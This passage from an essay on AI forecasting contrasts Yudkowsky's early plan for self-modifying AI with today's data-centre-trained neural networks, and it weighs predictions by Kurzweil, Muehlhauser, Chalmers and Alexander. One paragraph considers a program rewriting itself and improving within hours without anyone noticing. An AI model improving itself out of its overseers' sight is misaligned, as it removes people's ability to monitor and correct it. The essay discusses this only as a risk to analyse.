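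Yudkowsky planned to design AI from a theory. In 2011 he told the mathematician John Baez that he would finish a book on rationality, study mathematics for at least a year, and then work on the decision theory of self-modifying programs. After that he hoped to "implement it and run the AI".

This plan did not seem to need much hardware. When a commenter in *Less Wrong Q&A with Eliezer Yudkowsky* objected that the Singularity Institute couldn't afford the computers for human-level AI, Yudkowsky replied, "And so the utter difference of working assumptions is revealed." Another reader estimated that if one supercomputer could simulate 10,000 neurons, simulating a brain of 100 billion would take ten million supercomputers, which would cost $13 trillion at $1.3 million each. That estimate is for emulation, so it is a poor guide to the cost of a neural network, but the first commenter was right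 that money would matter. The leading systems of 2026 are large neural networks that companies train in data centres costing billions of dollars. Nobody has emulated a human brain. AI now writes much of the code at some of these companies, but they still train new networks instead of leaving one program to rewrite itself.

The community's mistake about how human-level AI would be built does not make human-level AI any less likely, because it is defined by what a machine can do, not how it works. Muehlhauser argued in 2016 that machines' abilities are probably easier to predict than their methods, because the economic incentives are stronger for particular abilities than for particular methods. For example, a company that wants cheap translation doesn't care whether the translator is a neural network.

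The mistake weakens some of the reasons behind the dates. If human-level AI arrives in 2029 as a trained neural network, Kurzweil will have been right about the date but wrong to expect that it would come from emulating a brain.

The route matters more for the second step. A program that could rewrite itself on ordinary computers might improve in hours without anyone noticing, which is close to what Yudkowsky feared in 2008. A neural network that needs months of training in a huge data centre would probably improve more slowly, giving competitors more time to catch up. But neural networks are easier to extend than emulated brains, so the actual route supports Chalmers's step from human-level AI to AI+ more than emulation would have.

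*My AI Opinions* says progress might slow near human level because of the limits of training data and the unevenness of AI's skills. An AI might beat an expert because it is vastly better at some parts of a job while still hopeless at others, but Alexander thinks true genius would require it to perfect a large set of skills.
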